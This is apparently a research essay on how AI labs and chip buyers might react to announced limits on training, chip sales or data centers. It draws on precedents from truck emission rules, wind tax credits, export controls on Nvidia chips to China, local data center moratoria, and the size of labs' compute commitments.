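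Lam and Bausell (2007) studied an earlier standard, using data on American and Canadian truck production from 1992 to 2003. Production rose by 20 to 23 percent in the six months before the deadline. They think early buying may explain the rise, but say buyers might also have been responding to other uncertainties. Industry analysts estimated that buyers made about 55,000 purchases early, ahead of the 2007 standard (Smith and Lockridge, 2007, *2007 Truck Market*). Dealers also stocked up on trucks with the old engines.

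The main difficulty with all these estimates is that a national standard affects every truck buyer on the same day. This leaves no unaffected buyers for comparison, so purchases driven by a freight boom just before a deadline could look like a rush to avoid the standard.

The consultancy ERM (2022) tried to deal with this by comparing heavy trucks with cars and light trucks around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014. Its models of sales and production generally did not support early buying, although some of the effects were statistically significant. It found no effect on manufacturing jobs. Cars are an imperfect comparison because their sales depend more on households than on freight. ERM's results make the size of the rush less certain, but they don't rule out that the rules contributed to the earlier spikes.

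Buyers might not have rushed to buy trucks before the 2014 standard, which limited greenhouse gases, because the new trucks' fuel savings gave them more reason to wait. According to an explanation quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says No Evidence of Truck Prebuys*, a new truck cost about $6,000 more but saved about 2,900 gallons a year for a fleet that drove each truck 100,000 miles. At $3 a gallon, the savings would cover the extra cost in a little over eight months.

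A federal tax credit paid American wind farms for the electricity they produced in their first ten years. Congress repeatedly let the credit expire or come close to expiring, but farms that had already qualified kept it. The credit was due to end in December 2012, and developers installed about 13 gigawatts of wind power that year and about 1 gigawatt in 2013.

A change in the qualifying rules contributed to this swing, along with the expected loss of the credit. When Congress renewed the credit in January 2013, it required projects to start construction by the end of the year instead of finishing it, so developers had less reason to finish anything in 2013. If an AI rule exempted existing data centers, the definition of "existing" would matter in the same way. A lab would rush to finish a site if the word meant completed, and to break ground if it included sites under construction.

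Some landowners in North Carolina faced a restriction with no fixed date. The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird, nests in old pines, and once it moves in, federal law can stop the owner from cutting the trees. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied more than 1,000 forest plots between 1984 and 1990. Owners whose land was closer to the birds were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger. But woodpeckers don't settle at random, so land near them may differ in other ways that affect when it pays to cut.

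This law restricted the cutting of standing trees but let owners keep the money from trees they had already cut, much as a ban on training might let a lab keep the models it had already finished. Landowners could also prevent the restriction from ever applying by cutting their pines before they were old enough to attract the birds.

### Do exemptions make the difference?

Evidence from trucks and wind farms fits fairly well with the prediction that buyers move purchases forward when a rule exempts existing assets, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The 2014 truck standard shows that a deadline isn't enough by itself. Buyers rush only if what they can buy now will still compare well with what they could buy later.

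Chip buyers often know that a better chip is coming, which should make them behave more like the truck buyers of 2014. But those buyers could still get the better truck after the deadline. A lab facing a ban on purchases could not get the better chip, so it would be choosing between today's chip and no new chip.

Exemptions can also change what owners do with old equipment. The United States set sulfur standards for new power plants in the 1970s but largely exempted older ones. Di Maria and colleagues cite earlier research showing that owners responded by keeping old boilers running longer. If a government stopped the sale of new AI chips, labs would probably keep old chips longer too, including some they would otherwise have replaced to save electricity.

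The Acid Rain Program later applied to the power industry's existing assets, including many of those same old boilers, and their owners started buying cleaner coal years before the deadline. Of these cases, this comes closest to showing how one industry responds to both kinds of rule, and the responses were very different. The comparison is imperfect because the later program also let plants trade permits and gave them several ways to comply. Plants could keep running under the new limits, while a ban on frontier training would leave a lab no legal way to continue that training.

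There is less evidence that investment falls when a rule can apply to installed assets. Bohn and Deacon's drilling results support this prediction, but they compare countries that differ in many ways, and Merrill's results for American wells point in the opposite direction. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Kanzig and colleagues, 2026) notes that there has been little empirical evidence on how uncertainty about climate policy affects the wider economy. Together, the oil studies suggest that the time left before a rule takes effect matters as much as whether the rule applies to existing assets. An investment that recovers its cost before the deadline may be worthwhile even if it will be worth nothing afterwards.

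Evidence that owners use existing assets sooner when they expect a restriction is also mixed. Forest owners logged earlier when they feared losing the right to log, and oil prices moved as the green paradox predicts. But the effects of the climate bill were small, and most coal plants did not burn more before 1995. A lab with spare chips, short contracts and a training run ready to start would have more freedom to respond than those plants had.

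None of these studies measures whether firms acted early to get ahead of a rival. Truck fleets and wind developers compete, but buying a truck before a deadline does not normally give a fleet a permanent lead. The table therefore matches the cases only to the decisions to build and to use.

| Case | AI decision it resembles | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Oil drilling in insecure countries (Bohn and Deacon) | Build: whether to buy a cluster | A seized well earns its owner nothing, while a chip barred from training can still run inference |
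| Forests in insecure countries (Bohn and Deacon) | Use: when to train on installed chips | An uncut forest keeps growing, while idle chip time is lost |
| Oil and coal under a proposed climate bill (Norman and Schlenker; Lemoine) | Use: whether to train before a possible cap | Owners can store fuel and sell it later, but labs can't store chip time |
| Coal plants before 1995 (Di Maria and colleagues) | Use: whether to train more before an announced limit | Plants could comply and keep running, and most had long contracts |
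| Trucks before emission standards (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins; Lam and Bausell) | Build: whether to order chips before a purchase ban | Fleets could still buy new trucks after the deadline |
| Wind farms before the tax credit expired | Build: whether to finish a data center in time | Developers risked losing a subsidy, not the right to build, and Congress often renewed it |
| Timber near woodpeckers (Lueck and Michael) | Use: whether to train before a restriction arrives | Cutting early kept the restriction away, while a rushed training run could bring it closer |

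## Evidence from chip export controls and data center bans

Governments have already restricted AI hardware in two ways. Since 2022 the United States has limited which chips companies may sell to China, and more recently many American cities and counties, and one state, have paused or banned new data centers. Buyers and builders often saw these restrictions coming, and the rules mostly didn't apply to existing hardware. In theory, this should cause a rush to buy and build. There are signs of a rush in both cases, but it looks larger in orders and applications than in chips delivered or sites built.

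### Chinese orders before each tightening

The first controls, in fall 2022, stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips in China. They covered powerful chips that exchange data above a set speed, so Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers slower versions called the A800 and H800 (Fortune, 2023). In October 2023 the US government restricted those too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, went on sale in the first half of 2024 and has needed an export license since April 2025.

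Chinese buyers could therefore see that a legal chip might not stay legal for long. Two tightenings in the 30 months after October 2022 imply a closure rate of about 80 percent a year, though two events are too few for a reliable estimate. At that rate, and if chips already delivered were fully protected, the example chip from the investment theory would be worth buying once it earned 50 cents a year for each dollar it cost, instead of 77 cents.

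In August 2023, Data Center Dynamics relayed a Financial Times report that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, amid fears that Washington would restrict the A800 next. About $1 billion was for chips due that year, including some 100,000 A800s, and $4 billion was for 2024. Nvidia, however, told Yicai that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data center equipment and often order many months ahead (Qian 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*).

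Ordering chips before an export control protects the buyer only if they arrive before the control takes effect, and most of this order was too late. The new rules came two months after the order. They were supposed to take effect after 30 days, but within a week the government told Nvidia that they applied to its chips immediately. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023), Nvidia might have to cancel more than $5 billion of sales.

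Chinese companies also stocked up on what they needed to make their own AI chips. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and several startups were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips. Chinese customers provided about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of that year, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December. China's share of machine sales at ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto chips, rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, when new Dutch export rules took effect. ASML attributed much of the rise to older orders it could finally fill.

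The best evidence of stockpiling concerns Nvidia's H20 chip. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing for a restriction in 2024, according to a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA. They asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply worth more than $12 billion, ideally by the end of May 2025. A Chinese technology executive told Nikkei that the industry had widely expected the restriction. MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (2025), citing The Information, reports at least $16 billion of orders from Chinese companies in the first three months of 2025.

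Demand for DeepSeek's cheap and capable models gave the companies another reason to buy. In February, Fortune (2025) cited a Reuters report that the same three companies had increased their H20 orders because of this demand. Tencent had begun adding DeepSeek to WeChat, its messaging app. Demand alone might explain why the companies wanted a million chips, but it explains less well why they wanted a year's supply by May.

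The companies did not get everything they ordered. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025, and reported that the new license requirement had kept it from shipping another $2.5 billion. Even if all $4.6 billion in sales came from the rush, that would cover less than 40 percent of the $12 billion the three companies reportedly ordered.

### What the buyers did with the chips

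Export controls limit Chinese companies' chip purchases but leave them free to train at any time on chips they already have. The controls therefore give a company no reason to train earlier, even if it buys chips early, and some reason to spread its training over a longer period, since replacement chips may be hard to get.

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in less than two months. By then, the United States had restricted exports of the H800 to China for more than a year. The case shows that chips bought before a restriction can remain useful for training long afterwards, though DeepSeek has not said whether it bought them because it expected the restriction.

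The H20 stock probably went mainly to inference. According to Nikkei, the H20 has about a tenth of the H100's computing power for training and a fifth of its capability for inference. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told the newspaper that the chip's configuration suits inference and that many large Chinese models are trained on H100s and H800s bought earlier. He warned that training of advanced models would suffer if those stocks ran out.

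This is one engineer's account, and no public record appears to show how any of the buyers divided its chips between training and inference. If Lee is right, though, many of the chips bought in the largest known rush were for serving customers, and a training cap would give companies little reason to hurry such purchases.

### Nvidia's unsold H20s

The April 2025 restriction also stranded hardware that had not yet reached buyers. Nvidia had built the H20 for one market, and the license requirement left it with finished chips, parts and supplier commitments that it could no longer use as planned. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge, an accounting loss on inventory and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to recover the value of. The final charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials.

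In the next quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of its H20 stock to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the earlier charge. The chips worked as well as before, but most customers outside China could buy something better. A frontier training cluster is less tied to one use than the H20 was to one market, so it should normally keep a larger share of its value under restrictions.

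The rush may have increased Nvidia's loss. When customers want a year's supply by May, a manufacturer has reason to build more stock, and if the restriction takes effect before the chips ship, the manufacturer is left with unsold chips. Buyers can therefore shift part of the risk of a restriction back to their supplier, unless the supplier requires payment upfront.

### When governments change their minds

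Either the US or the Chinese government can block Nvidia's chip sales in China, so lifting US restrictions may not restore the value of stranded chips. In July 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would license H20 sales after all, but Chinese officials were by then discouraging companies from buying them. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. In September, China's internet regulator told companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands.

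The US loosened its policy further in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, case by case instead of normally refusing them. Wondrasek, writing on a software company's blog, reports that Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s, though a blog is weak evidence for so large a number. At $27,000 each, the chips would cost over $54 billion before a 25 percent US tariff. Wondrasek also reports that Chinese customs officials had told logistics firms to pause deliveries, and that buyers had to pay in full upfront and could not cancel. Those terms would put the risk of another closure of the market on the buyers, whereas in 2025 much of that risk fell on Nvidia.

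On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader restriction, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. It was dropped before it took effect. According to the law firm Steptoe, the rule would have largely exempted close allies and kept the existing controls on China and Russia. Other countries, a majority of US trading partners, could each have ordered up to 50,000 H100-equivalent chips through 2027, or twice that if their governments signed an agreement with Washington. Companies could have applied for separate allowances. The rule would also have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

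Companies had until May 15 to comply, but the Trump administration announced days earlier that it was withdrawing the rule. Buyers in the middle countries who had hurried to order chips would have been avoiding a limit that never took effect. Some of those who waited did well. Chavez (2025) writes in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a preliminary agreement would reportedly let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer chips a year. About 100,000 of these would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In October 2025 the two governments were still negotiating the details.

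After such a reversal, buyers should think the next announced limit is less likely to take effect, and expect it to end sooner if it does. Expecting a shorter limit greatly weakens the incentive to rush. Suppose the same example chip earns 65 cents a year for each dollar it costs, which makes it worth about $1.63. A buyer who waits too long then loses 63 cents per dollar of planned purchases if the ban is permanent. If the ban lasts a year and the buyer can then get an equally good chip at the same price, the loss is only about 6 cents.

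The calculation leaves out competition. A Chinese company that cannot buy chips for a year falls behind American companies that can, and it may never catch up. When the rules briefly allow purchases, a company also has reason to buy at once, even if it expects more chances later. If Wondrasek's figure for the H200 is roughly right, Chinese buyers were still unwilling to wait after years of policy reversals.

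### Other suppliers and other countries

Buyers can also respond to the threat of a restriction by looking for chips it doesn't cover. Nikkei reported that Chinese data center companies sped up testing of domestic chips, such as Huawei's Ascend line, after the April 2025 rule. Huawei had just introduced a system that links 384 of these chips to compete with Nvidia's best. TechNode (2025), also citing Nikkei, reported that Huawei could produce at least 750,000 Ascend chips. Lee thought domestic chips could partly replace the H20 for small and midsize models, but that using them to run and improve large models would be much harder.

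By late 2026, Huawei's chips were handling more AI work. In December, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already serving substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Serving traffic is inference, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek could train frontier models without Nvidia. A company with a usable second supplier has less to lose from further export controls, so it has less reason to stockpile chips.

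Some Chinese companies kept using Nvidia's chips outside China. According to Nikkei, they were looking into buying chips there, where the controls didn't apply, and setting up foreign subsidiaries. Alibaba already ran data centers in 13 countries besides mainland China and Hong Kong. Others smuggled chips into China. Steptoe cites a 2023 estimate by the Center for a New American Security of up to 12,500 smuggled chips a year, and notes that the true number may be far higher.

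### Local limits on data centers

American opposition to data centers has grown quickly, mostly because of their effects on electricity bills, water and neighborhoods. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose to limit development in 40 of them. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tally, also lists six earlier votes in 2026, all of which favored limits. Four more measures were due in December, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).

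Voters banned less than these results suggest. Of the 50 measures that Montminy lists for the year, 24 are bans or moratoria, many aimed at sites that would draw 25 megawatts or more. Ten are nonbinding advisory votes, and others concern a single project or set conditions for approval. No state held a statewide vote.

More than 100 localities paused data center construction in the year to May 2026, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to do the same (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In July, New York imposed the first statewide pause. For one year, the state will not issue certain environmental permits to data centers expected to draw more than 50 megawatts, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. The legislature had passed a stricter bill with a threshold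 of 20 megawatts, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it.

WilmerHale also describes a federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, which comes closer to restricting AI itself. It would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Like the local pauses, it would not restrict training in existing data centers.

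### Vested rights

If the rules change partway through a project, a developer whose rights have vested can finish it under the old rules. States differ on when rights vest. In Washington State, a complete building permit application is generally enough, while many other states require the permit itself and substantial spending that relied on it.

Local governments can also write their own exemptions. Charlotte, North Carolina, paused new data centers for 150 days but exempted projects with valid building permits and completed applications, according to The Real Deal's *Charlotte giving red light to data center projects for 150 days* (2026). S&P Global reports that an 18-month pause in Montgomery County, Maryland, covers any project that has not yet received a building permit, even if the developer has already applied for one.

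Lawyers have told their clients to act on these differences. When Prince William County, Virginia, began considering tighter rules in March 2026, Venable's *Prince William County Moves to Eliminate By-Right Data Center Development* (2026) urged developers to "act now to evaluate and protect their development rights". WilmerHale advises developers to get key permits and keep records of what they spend relying on current rules.

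Money already spent on a project can matter in court. One developer says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center in Chatham County, North Carolina, after the county confirmed that it could build there. The developer is now suing to overturn the county's moratorium. In Hill County, Texas, another developer sued for $100 million, and the county repealed its moratorium two weeks after adopting it.

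A successful early filing can save a developer far more than the application costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay would cost their illustrative 100-megawatt site $178 million and a six-month delay $353 million. The cost of a 150-day pause would fall between the two. A developer that later changes its mind can normally abandon the application.

### Who hurried to file

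There appears to be no public count of the permit applications that developers filed early to beat building bans. The closest substitute comes from Arizona, which paused a tax break rather than construction. Governor Katie Hobbs signed the three-year pause on June 13, 2026, and it took effect on July 1. Existing participants kept their exemptions, according to The Copper Courier's *Data center developers rush for Arizona tax breaks before three-year moratorium*.

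Developers submitted 113 applications for the tax break between June 15 and June 30, compared with 123 in the previous 13 years, according to Axios' *Two-week surge in data center tax break applications rivals 13-year total* (2026). Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that typical state tax incentives for a 100-megawatt site are worth $338 million, nearly as much as avoiding a six-month delay.

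It's hard to say how much construction those applications will bring forward. Many came from companies that wanted to expand existing sites. Russell Smoldon, a data center industry lobbyist, thought most of the rest came from landowners with no tenants or firm plans, and he doubted that most of those would lead to data centers. An approved developer has five years to make the required investment, which is $50 million in the larger counties. Applying therefore gave developers a cheap option to build later with the tax break, so even those unsure whether they would ever build had reason to apply.

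Evidence on data center bans comes from individual cities. GeekWire reported that Digital Realty filed plans for a six-story building in downtown Seattle, with four floors of data center, while the city council was considering a one-year ban. The council passed the ban in June 2026. One council member said it "does not stop AI or data centers" (Seattle City Council, *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*, 2026).

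At least two Seattle projects entered the permit process in time to go ahead despite the city's moratorium, according to Krieg (2026), in *Seattle’s Historic Moratorium Didn’t Stop This Data Center*. One is Digital Realty's building, and the other is a nine-story data center elsewhere in the city. Krieg's outlet opposes the projects, but the estimate that they would add nearly 100 megawatts of peak demand comes from the Seattle Times.

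The same threat led other developers in Seattle to leave rather than hurry. Four companies had asked the city's electric utility about building five data centers, with a combined demand of up to 369 megawatts. Government Technology's *Data Center Developers Pull Seattle Plans Amid Opposition* reports that two developers withdrew their plans just before council members announced the proposed ban. They may have left because a company needs a site and a design before it can file, and those without them could not have filed before the ban.

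Developers in Aurora, Colorado, had about a month's warning of a data center moratorium. The city council rejected a moratorium in late October 2026, according to Harford's *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'* (2026), then passed one on November 23. Microsoft had applied in October to build a 385,000-square-foot data center and revised its plans on November 20. The city began reviewing the application on the day of the vote, hours before the council met, according to The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026).

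Microsoft's data center project in Aurora is going ahead, while another company, Vantage, gave up its proposed site after neighbors objected, according to *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations* (Harford, 2026). The dates suggest that Microsoft rushed to file its application, but they don't prove it, since the company already owned the land and may have planned to apply that fall anyway.

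### Exemptions that stop a rush, or disappear

A government can prevent a last-minute rush of applications by setting a cutoff date that has already passed. In March 2025, Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, voted to require individual approval for new ones. According to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*, the county exempted only applications submitted before February 12, which Data Center Dynamics notes was the date of the public hearing on the change. Developers who expected the change could still have filed months earlier, because the county had been discussing it since the previous summer.

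Governments can also take exemptions away. Fox 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* reports that in 2026 Loudoun's board considered an expiry date for earlier approvals, which would have stopped 23 protected projects, but delayed the decision to get legal advice. In Oldham County, Kentucky, a draft moratorium exempted applications already on file, but the final version did not. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that a developer who had applied to build a 100-megawatt data center then abandoned the project.

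Even full approval may not end a dispute over a data center. Prince William County approved an enormous data center campus by a 4–3 vote in December 2023, against the advice of its planning staff. Data Center Frontier's *When Buildability Breaks* explains that opponents then challenged the approval in court over whether the county had followed the required procedure. A developer who pushes for a quick decision may give opponents more procedural mistakes to find.

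### From hardware limits to a limit on training

Both cases support the prediction that buyers act early when a rule will spare what they already have, as truck fleets and wind developers did. They also suggest that practical delays limit the rush. Nvidia could not deliver a million H20s in a few months, and a developer without a site could not file for a permit in a few weeks. A lab starting a training run on installed chips faces fewer such delays, so it might respond to a threatened cap faster than Chinese companies could respond to a threatened chip ban.

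These cases can't show whether a lab would train more now if it expected training to be banned later. Chinese labs under export controls can still train on the chips they have, and American labs can still train in existing data centers during a zoning pause. Neither rule threatens to make training itself illegal, so neither gives labs that reason to hurry. DeepSeek used H800s a year after they were restricted, which a ban on training would have prohibited.

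These cases also provide little evidence about rules that reduce the value of installed hardware. Oldham County's developer lost protection for an application, not for a running cluster. Nvidia took its H20 loss as a seller, on unsold products made for a single market.

Fear of a ban is also hard to separate from fear of rivals. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent competed for the same H20s, and sources told Nikkei that ByteDance was among the most aggressive buyers. Each company may have hurried to buy because it expected a ban, because its competitors were hurrying, or because it needed the chips for customers. To separate these motives, a researcher would need to compare companies that faced the same threat but different competition. The reported orders don't allow that comparison because they are totals for several companies.

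A company's response to a restriction also depends on whether it can move elsewhere. Vantage could look for another site, and Alibaba could use data centers abroad. If a training limit applied in only one country, labs might move some of their training to another and would have less reason to finish it before the limit began. If all the leading AI countries enforced a limit, labs would lose that option, and the months before it began would be more valuable to them. No government has yet imposed either kind of limit. If one announced a cap in advance, the most useful evidence would be the share of each lab's compute used for training before the announcement and in the months after it.

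## How much AI hardware is exposed, and who would bear the loss

How strongly a company reacts to the threat of closure should depend on how much it could lose. There appears to be no public estimate of how much AI hardware a restriction would strand. Climate economists have made such estimates for oil, gas and coal for more than a decade, and most of their method also applies to AI hardware.

### From reserves to owners

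McGlade and Ekins (2015), in *The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming to 2 °C*, used a model of the world's energy system to find the cheapest way to meet energy needs within a carbon limit. In that scenario, about a third of oil reserves, half of gas reserves and more than 80 percent of coal reserves would stay in the ground until 2050. These shares don't measure how much money is at risk, because some reserves are far more profitable than others.

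*Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (Semieniuk et al., 2022) estimates that oil and gas producers would lose more than $1 trillion in future profits if investors changed their expectations about climate policy. It traces the ownership of 43,439 oil and gas production assets through a network of 1.8 million companies and finds that most of the loss would fall on private investors in rich countries, partly through pension funds.

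For compute, the equivalent estimate is the hardware's cost multiplied by the fraction of its working life left at closure and by the share of value that closure would destroy. This is cruder than the earlier valuation formula because it ignores discounting and assumes that value falls evenly with age. The last step is to find out who has promised to pay for the hardware.

### How long a chip lasts

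Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, argues that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years, while the companies that own them spread the cost over five or six. The draft paper behind this argument, *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), relies partly on an unnamed Google architect's estimate that chips running at 60 to 70 percent of capacity last one or two years, and three at most. It also cites Nvidia's GB200, which runs models four to five times faster than the H100 of two years earlier. One anonymous engineer's estimate is weak evidence for physical wear, so the argument depends mainly on obsolescence.

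Rental prices suggest a longer useful life. In November 2025 Michael Intrator, chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave, said that customers had booked all of its A100 chips, a 2020 design. When a contract for some H100s ended, he said, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95 percent of the original price. CoreWeave has an interest in saying so, but the market still looked tight in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts that quarter and paid significantly more for it than for comparable compute on multi-year terms.

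Both sides could be right. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* estimates that running a model on three-year-old H100s costs about five times as much as on GB200s. If GB200s were plentiful, hardly anyone would pay close to the original price for an H100, so high rents probably reflect a shortage. The useful life of a chip therefore depends partly on the type of restriction. A ban on training would ease the shortage by freeing chips for other work, and older chips would be the first to become unprofitable, while a ban on new chips would prolong the shortage.

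Estimates of exposure based on company accounts can be too high if chips lose their value faster than the accounts assume. Two years after installation, a chip depreciated over six years still has two thirds of its cost on the books. If its real life is three years, only one third of its value remains. After a closure, the owner would have to write off the extra third at once, so part of the apparent loss from regulation would be due to the chip's age.

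### Would customers use the training chips?

The share of the hardware's value that would survive restrictions depends on whether training chips can serve customers and whether there is enough customer demand. OpenAI's descriptions differ on how easily chips can switch between training and serving customers. Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much demand a switch would require.

Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic spent about $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. If nearly all of that was for compute, only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute served customers. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of compute and infrastructure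 costs for research and development alone, which is more than Zinner's total for all compute and infrastructure, so the two accounts must be counting different things.

If the quarter is about right, moving all the other chips to inference would give Anthropic nearly four times as much capacity to sell. Revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, and at that pace demand would catch up in about ten months. But the quarter added $5.4 billion of revenue, less than the $6.8 billion added in the one before. If Anthropic kept adding $5.4 billion a quarter, demand would take more than two years to catch up, and a chip with a three-year life would by then be nearly worn out. (Both figures assume that prices and the amount of compute each customer needs stay the same.)

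Closure would probably make it harder for a lab to sell spare capacity, because new models are one reason customers buy more, and rival labs would be trying to sell their own spare capacity. Not all research compute goes to frontier training, though, so a rule that allowed experiments and small models would leave some of it in use.

### Chips, buildings and power

Kshirsagar cites a McKinsey projection that about 60 percent of AI infrastructure spending over five years will go to computing hardware, 25 percent to power and cooling, and 15 percent to construction. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at about 80 percent of a data center's cost. The two estimates may differ because they define equipment differently.

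The table applies McKinsey's split to $100 billion of new data centers and assumes that closure comes two years after they open. It also assumes that a training ban destroys 30 percent of all remaining value, and that a ban on new chips leaves installed chips unharmed but destroys 60 percent of the value of buildings and power equipment, because no new chips could replace the old ones when they wore out. The lifetimes and percentages are illustrative, except for the two disputed chip lifetimes.

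| Part | Cost | Working life | Value left after two years | Loss from a training ban | Loss from a ban on new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, if they last 3 years | $60bn | 3 years | $20bn | $6bn | none |
| Chips, if they last 6 years | $60bn | 6 years | $40bn | $12bn | none |
| Power and cooling | $25bn | 20 years | $22.5bn | $6.8bn | $13.5bn |
| Buildings | $15bn | 30 years | $14bn | $4.2bn | $8.4bn |

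The training ban strands about $17 billion with short-lived chips and $23 billion with long-lived ones. The ban on new chips strands about $22 billion. The totals are similar, but the losses fall on different people because the company that owns the chips often doesn't own the building or the power lines.

If the percentage losses estimated for a training ban applied to all of the $670 billion that the Carnegie team expected the biggest US technology companies to spend in 2026, the loss would be $114 billion to $154 billion. If only a quarter of the hardware were for frontier training, it would be about $30 billion to $40 billion. Neither estimate includes losses to other companies' inference businesses when chips freed from training push prices down.

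### How early a lab has to commit

A lab can avoid some of this loss if it can wait for news about regulation before it spends. Epoch AI estimates that renting up to $30 million of compute takes almost no time, while buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and projects of $10 billion to $30 billion take two to three. Projects of around $300 billion require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

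At a closure rate of 10 percent a year, there is about a 5 percent chance that closure comes before a half-year chip order arrives. The chance is about 23 percent for a data center that takes two and a half years to build, and 38 percent for a factory that takes four and a half. The largest projects are therefore usually the most likely to be unfinished when closure comes. They are usually also the hardest to rush, though the AI company xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, according to Epoch AI.

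Under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic now secures data center space early but waits to commit to leasing chips until it knows better how many it needs, according to Cape Fear Advisors. This leaves it holding long leases on the buildings, which the table suggests could lose the most under a ban on new chips.

### Contracts that run whether or not the chips do

Anthropic's S-1, filed on October 26, 2026, gives the most detailed public account of what a frontier lab owes for compute. An S-1 is the document a US company must publish before it first sells shares to the public.

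Zinner reports that Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033, about $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Anthropic owes these minimums even if it uses less compute than agreed. It can cancel an agreement as a whole only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. Zinner lists no right to cancel if a law forbids training, although the Google and Amazon agreements allow certain adjustments and exceptions.

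If a training ban took effect, these contracts would therefore leave much of the loss with Anthropic, even though it doesn't own the chips. Kahn reports that Anthropic has at least $475 billion of cloud commitments, while its customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services as of June.

The total has since grown. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a November 10 amendment lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations for Anthropic, mostly for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

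As a rough test, suppose a ban on training stopped Anthropic's revenue from growing beyond its third-quarter level of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. That would nearly cover the first year's payments under its contracts, but from then until the end of 2030 the payments would average about $117 billion a year. A ban could therefore put Anthropic in trouble even if it lost no customers, because it needs the growth that better models were supposed to bring to pay for the contracts.

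Anthropic has some protection. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of its commitments either come with a right to cancel or depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance. If none of that had to be paid and all of it had been due by 2030, the later payments would average closer to $53 billion a year. Tully reports that Anthropic also holds $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

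### When the lab cannot pay

A contract moves the loss to the lab only as long as the lab can pay. The cloud companies bear the rest, and some of them are also Anthropic's investors. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares this year under an agreement that offers up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion and offers up to $15 billion more.

Much of this extra money might not arrive if there were a closure. Google's offer depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer payment if Anthropic misses the targets. Amazon's money comes in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. A rule that slowed sales or construction could therefore cut off financing when Anthropic most needed it.

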